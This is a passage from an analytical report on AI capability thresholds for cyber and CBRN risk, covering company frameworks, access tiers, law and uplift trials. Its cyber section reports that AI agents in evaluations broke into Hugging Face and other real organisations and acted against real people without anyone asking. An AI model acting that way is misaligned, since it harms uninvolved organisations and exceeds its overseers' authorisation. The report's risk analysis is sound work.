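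However, if assessors can never rule a threshold out, every new model will need the same safeguards under this rule, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. Publishing an estimate of p would help, because "cannot rule out" could mean 5 percent or 60 percent, which warrant different levels of caution.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic applied their thresholds in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Before it was certain, OpenAI paused a significant amount of research related to Astra or to cybersecurity until the work could meet a stricter security standard. Within about a month of the announcement, it declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

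On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not ban the release of models rated Critical, its highest level. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards for Astra, which is rated Critical, include monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity and training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI admits that the limits will also block some legitimate security work.

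OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra*, describes the threshold more loosely than its framework does. The framework requires a model to develop working attacks "without human intervention", while the announcement describes a model working "without a person guiding each step". A model that occasionally needed a person's help would fit the announcement's description but not the framework's. OpenAI may only have wanted plainer language, but the difference matters because this is the first Critical rating.

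A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, received the same rating in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), 588 of them previously unknown.

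Those remarkable numbers support the claim that the model can find and exploit new flaws in important software, but they don't show that it meets the whole definition. The threshold refers to "many" systems, while the figures cover only Firefox and Linux and don't show how much the researchers contributed. OpenAI may have better evidence from its other tests.

A capability level doesn't determine who gets access, even within one company. Of the two Critical models, OpenAI released Astra broadly, with restrictions on what it will do, but offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers.

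A company can also hold a model back without having a threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, yet it kept Mythos from general release because of its cyber abilities. That may have been the more cautious decision, but an outsider could not have predicted it from Anthropic's published thresholds.

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic training, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons for teams that include experts. As with Opus 4.6, "not at CB-2" could mean that the evidence ruled the threshold out or that it was too weak to show that the model had reached it. A company should state which it means, because only the first is reassuring.

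### Setting access by level

A proposal called differential access would tie a model's cyber level more closely to who may use it. Its supporters recommend using UK AISI's scale from 0 to 6. A developer would promote wide access to weaker models, manage access to stronger ones, and deny access to the strongest by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. If a model had different levels in different areas, the highest would count.

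Under managed access, restrictions also depend on the user's role. Makers of operating systems and major security products might get a version with minimal safeguards. A smaller security company might be allowed to use the model to develop an attack that proves a flaw is real, but not to develop a detailed plan for using that attack against a particular target. Everyone else would get the usual restrictions.

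The aim is to give defenders a head start. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, attackers may later steal it or build their own, and defenders would face those attacks without having used a similar model. Restricting access too tightly could also exclude schools, hospitals and water companies, which are frequent targets but seldom have the staff to pass a demanding security check. The proposal therefore gives priority to suppliers whose products protect many such organisations.

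OpenAI's Daybreak Red programme is an example of managed access. It supplies GPT-6 Cyber to customers for authorised security work. They can test how attackers would exploit a flaw, work that a general model's restrictions may block.

The proposal's weak point is that it doesn't set the level on the scale at which one approach should replace another. It reserves denial by default for extreme abilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded hacker the power of a state, but UK AISI has published no tests for the two state levels, 5 and 6. A developer that waited for a test result at either level would never deny access. It would be safer to treat a model that passes nearly all the expert tasks as a possible 5.

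Safeguards limit what a particular user can get from a model without reducing what the model can do. Supporters confuse the two when they also suggest that safeguards can lower a model's capability level enough to allow wider access. If a user gets around the refusals, or a thief copies the model, the original ability is still there. Assessors should record the model's full level and state separately which safeguards apply to each group of users.

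### How the law uses levels

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, includes a skill level in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers, among other dangers, a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage.

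The law does not define "expert-level". The phrase most naturally means help as good as an expert would give, whoever the user is. Most company thresholds, by contrast, specify who receives the help. Models that outscore virologists on written questions may already give expert-level assistance, so how the law applies to them depends largely on whether that help would materially contribute to mass harm.

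For cyberattacks, SB 53's definition depends on agency instead. It covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of the skill required. An expert attacker who used a model as an adviser would therefore seem to fall outside this part of the definition, although the attack could be just as destructive.

The billion-dollar figure in SB 53 is also easy to misapply, because it covers property damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, which combines losses from many incidents and includes spending on defence. A 0.2 percent increase in that total would be a billion dollars. A model could easily add that much by making thousands of small frauds slightly more profitable, without creating a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

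SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but SaferAI points out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law may reward vague wording, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to act on "significant" uplift than a promise to act at a specific number.

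The European Union takes a similar approach but gives companies more instructions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Companies choose their own levels, which the code calls "systemic risk tiers", but these must be measurable and defined in terms of what a model can do.

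OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the EU's language of systemic risk. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that significantly increase the harm a cyberattack could do. The second category could include models that help skilled attackers, whom most company thresholds neglect, but "significantly" is no easier to measure here than in those thresholds.

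The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the highest tier, the company therefore has to add another, describing what an even more dangerous model could do.

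## Does a high level mean a model could enable serious harm?

Company thresholds assume that a sufficiently capable model could help someone cause serious harm. For a high capability level to justify that conclusion, five things have to be true:

1. The model performs at a high level on tests.
2. The tests cover the steps that hold attackers back.
3. The model passes its ability on to a user, or acts alone.
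4. The user gains more from the model than from other sources.
5. No remaining barrier stops the harm.

An assessor can be fairly sure of each premise and still quite unsure of the conclusion. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each premise, given those before it, should be only about 59 percent sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a premise is false, the model could still be unsafe because the harm might come about another way, and the next model might make the premise true.

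### Are the scores really that high?

The latest models score 55 to 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, on a par with teams of top virologists, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Individual experts averaged 22 percent.

Models also outscored experts when AISI used photographs and beginners' questions, so their high scores probably don't depend on technical wording that a novice wouldn't use. The scores are probably a sound measure of what models can answer, but it is less clear how much else a person would need to cause serious harm.

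### Do the tests cover the steps that hold people back?

The best evidence comes from the 153-person laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

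Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble two plasmids and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

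Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

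The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the model group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled the results from all tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

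That suggests modest help, though the interval still includes no effect. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* This is a reasonable reading for novices using mid-2025 models, but not more broadly.

The low completion rates could reflect a lack of manual skill, a form of tacit knowledge. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to pipette (measure out tiny volumes of liquid) correctly. So few people in the trial met its pipetting standard at first that, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks. But growing cells was easier than expected, and more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model.

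Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The cell-growing result supports them. They also claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, but that claim is much harder to check.

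Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many failures began at a computer. (This is not the Rodriguez who tested Gemini.) They went through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the plasmid task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them.

Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

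If all 60 had succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have made the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who identified the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But bad advice from the models clearly caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. The reanalysis also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. It doesn't show that better advice would have led to more finished viruses.

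AISI had already found a similar weakness in 2025 with its plasmid tests, so assessors had a test for one of the steps that held novices back. Anyone who looked only at the models' high scores on written questions would have missed that weakness.

### Does the user get the model's ability?

A model can know the right answer without its user ending up with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much of the ability gets through on tasks done entirely at a computer. (The first author is not the Zhang who wrote the threat-actor taxonomy.)

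Fifty-seven novices took part in eight sets of tasks. Ten had no science background and answered questions, alternating between using several models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program in Python. Most did one longer design task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without, while experts using the internet scored 22 percent.

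But the novices often did worse than a model working alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, they scored 25 percent, while models alone scored 49 percent. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 28 percent while the best model scored 21 percent. That result is less reliable, because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

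Novices also struggled to tell good answers from bad ones. When people using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A mistake that would lose a few points in a test can waste days in a laboratory. Joe Torres, a researcher on the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

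It is unclear whether more practice with a model would help. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI says its internal studies suggest the opposite, but it gives no figures.

Developers shouldn't rely on users being bad at using models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 0.78 on Fragment Design with models and 0.17 without them. In the laboratory trial, however, models from the same period gave poor advice about choosing DNA pieces. The tasks differed, but the Fragment Design participants could program and had a precisely defined problem, so a somewhat more skilled user may get much more from the same model.

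### Does the model add more than other sources?

The trials give very different answers:

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence; estimated 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Digital biology questions and design tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63 to 6.87) |
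| AISI | Wrote a protocol for recovering a virus | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Reflection | Planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus in five hours | Another model | No statistically significant difference |

These results are compatible. A procedure that is correct in writing can still fail in the laboratory because of contamination, missed steps or bad measurements. If writing the protocol was never the main obstacle, a model could greatly improve people's protocols and still barely change how many of them finish the work.

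Part of the gap between "1.4 times" and "4.7 times" arises because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. In the laboratory trial, for example, models multiplied the success rate for growing cells by about 1.25, but multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

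The laboratory result is also the least certain, because only nine people completed the core sequence. It is out of date as well. According to METR (2026), the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is less than the estimated cost of LAB-Bench. Other laboratories could therefore afford to repeat the trial, but they would have to work faster to test a model while it is still new.

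Earlier trials mostly found that models gave little help. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. The larger effects in 2026 are consistent with better models giving more help, but the tasks and participants also changed.

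The measured benefit of a model depends as much on the comparison as on the model itself. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. People with models scored 0.53 and people without scored 0.58. Errors in running the task make that result less certain, but it suggests that much of a model's value may lie in finding the right source, so someone who already has the source may gain much less. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

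Reflection compared people using Beam with people using Kimi K3, and had no group that used only the internet. It concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". The design can't support that conclusion, because two very helpful models would also have produced similar plans. The comparison can show at most whether Beam adds anything to what Kimi K3 already provides. Reflection says the sample was too small even for a statistically significant result.

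### Expert instruction without uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to separate what a model can supply from what its users gain. The team, most of whom worked at Amazon or at the research company Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

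The framework first fixes who takes part and what they plan. Participants needed a little relevant education, such as one university course, but could not have finished a degree in the field. (The nuclear part had no minimum.) Their plans had to cover the main stages of an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which concerned obtaining and smuggling material. The model then had to meet four criteria:

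- **Material uplift.** Access to the model must improve at least one expert rating of the plans by a statistically significant amount, equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale. It must do this both for people who plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to revise a plan they wrote without it.
- **Expert-level instruction.** Experts must judge the instruction in at least 10 percent of cases to be as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD.
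- **Technical instruction.** In more than 70 percent of cases, the model must have given at least one scientific or technical instruction, which software detects by looking for keywords.
- **Reliability.** Experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of success must exceed a threshold based on past plots.

Gupta and colleagues count a model as exceeding the threshold only if it meets all four criteria. They report that 527 participants each had six hours to write a plan. One group then had four more hours to revise its plans with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with, and nobody carried any of them out.

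The model easily met the technical-instruction criterion in every field, scoring 96 to 98 percent. The other results are below, with the reliability thresholds in brackets.

| Field | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
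| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% for obtaining and smuggling material (17%) | Not assessed | No |

Expert-level instruction appeared in every field partly because the threshold is low, at one case in ten. The criterion also has no control group, so it shows what the model can supply but not what people could have found without the model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a "baseline capability".

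The chemical result shows that a high level may be weak evidence of a model's potential for serious harm. Experts rated 69 percent of the instruction as expert-level, yet access to the model produced no material uplift. The internet group may have found equally useful information, or the participants may have been unable to turn good advice into a better plan. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

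Nobody knows why radiological planning was the exception, and Gupta and colleagues list finding out as a high priority. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. Technical experts gave those plans an average 28 percent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 percent for plans that people wrote alone and then revised with the model. People may cling to a flawed first plan even when they get better advice. The group that used the model from the start also had only 35 people, fewer than in any other field.

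The reliability criterion makes the fields look more different than they are. Attackers used the agent in 214 of 387 past chemical plots but in only three of 42 radiological ones, so a chemical plan needs a 55 percent chance of delivery to pass and a radiological plan needs only 7 percent. The radiological plans had a 23 percent chance of delivery, which would have failed in chemistry or biology, and the chemical plans had an 11 percent chance, which would have passed as radiological. These different thresholds don't explain the difference in material uplift, because that criterion compares participants with each other.

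The rule for material uplift is also so strict that it could miss real danger. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing, but not people revising a plan, would count as giving no material uplift. Chemistry came close to the threshold on some operational measures, but only for revised plans. A model with "No" in the last column may therefore still have given some help.

Gupta and colleagues accept the fair criticism that a plan isn't an attack and that experts' estimates of success are guesses, but no ethical study could carry out the plans. The best substitute is to combine planning studies with laboratory trials that use harmless materials. In response to the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model, updated its content filter and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

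### What else could stop a biological attack?

Even the laboratory trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to carry out the stages as one continuous project. A lone attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention. Most attackers would also have to produce more of the agent, keep it stable and spread it, stages that few tests cover.

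Forecasters expect these barriers to offset part of any uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they predicted human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed fivefold uplift. These figures are only informed guesses, but a doubling would be very serious, even though it is much smaller than a fivefold increase.

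Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can stop some attackers by checking what customers request. But Chan and colleagues note that these checks have often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, which AI design tools can help disguise. They add that insiders can bypass many of the controls that would stop a stranger. So a barrier that would stop a lone novice may do little against a trained employee with laboratory access.

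Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments.

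People still built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. It worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with cells or animals. Turner concludes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with it. But the person who requests an experiment no longer needs the skill to perform it, so laboratory operators may have to check requests as carefully as suppliers check DNA orders.

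### Why the gap is narrower for cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the test involves the same kind of work as an attack. A model that takes over a simulated network sends commands to computers, as it would on a real one. This requires no laboratory or manual skill, and the result of each step is usually available within seconds.

When a model can carry out an attack alone, there is also much less doubt about whether a user can make use of its ability. A novice who can't judge the model's advice is at much less of a disadvantage if the model acts on that advice itself.

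AISI's simulations still leave out important obstacles, such as active defenders and, in some cases, the need to get into the network. Until 2026, a sceptic could reasonably argue that models might fail as soon as they were used against a real organisation.

Several accidents then weakened that argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. AISI's own pause came after test agents acted against real people.

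These cases are better evidence than any simulation that models can get into real systems. Nobody had asked for attacks on those organisations, so the models' success didn't depend on a skilled criminal directing them. The cases also show that a model can cause harm without a malicious user, which a threat model built around uplift would miss.

These cases are weaker evidence about how often an attack would succeed, because companies disclose the break-ins they find, and the number of targets that resisted is unknown. The OpenAI agents also had the resources of a leading AI company, and few criminals could run 1,200 of them at once. A break-in is also far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. To cause harm on that scale, an attacker would usually have to disrupt something vital and keep it from recovering.

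Defenders can act at any point before then. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Both came too late to prevent the break-in, but in a slower attack the same delay might have left time to limit the damage.

Zhang argues in his threat-actor study that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every one. He adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in their most important systems. He also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

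Once an attacker is inside a network, however, the defender can have the advantage. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each one has a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that stops it. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds only 19 percent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). A model that attacked quickly and noisily in an undefended simulation might do much worse on a network like that. But the calculation assumes that somebody responds to the alarm, and an attacker who tries ten such targets would still have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding against at least one.

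Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Once the developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, no attacker can exploit it on those machines, however capable their model is. A large technology company can patch its systems within days, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may take months or never do it, so a model far below expert level could do serious harm there.
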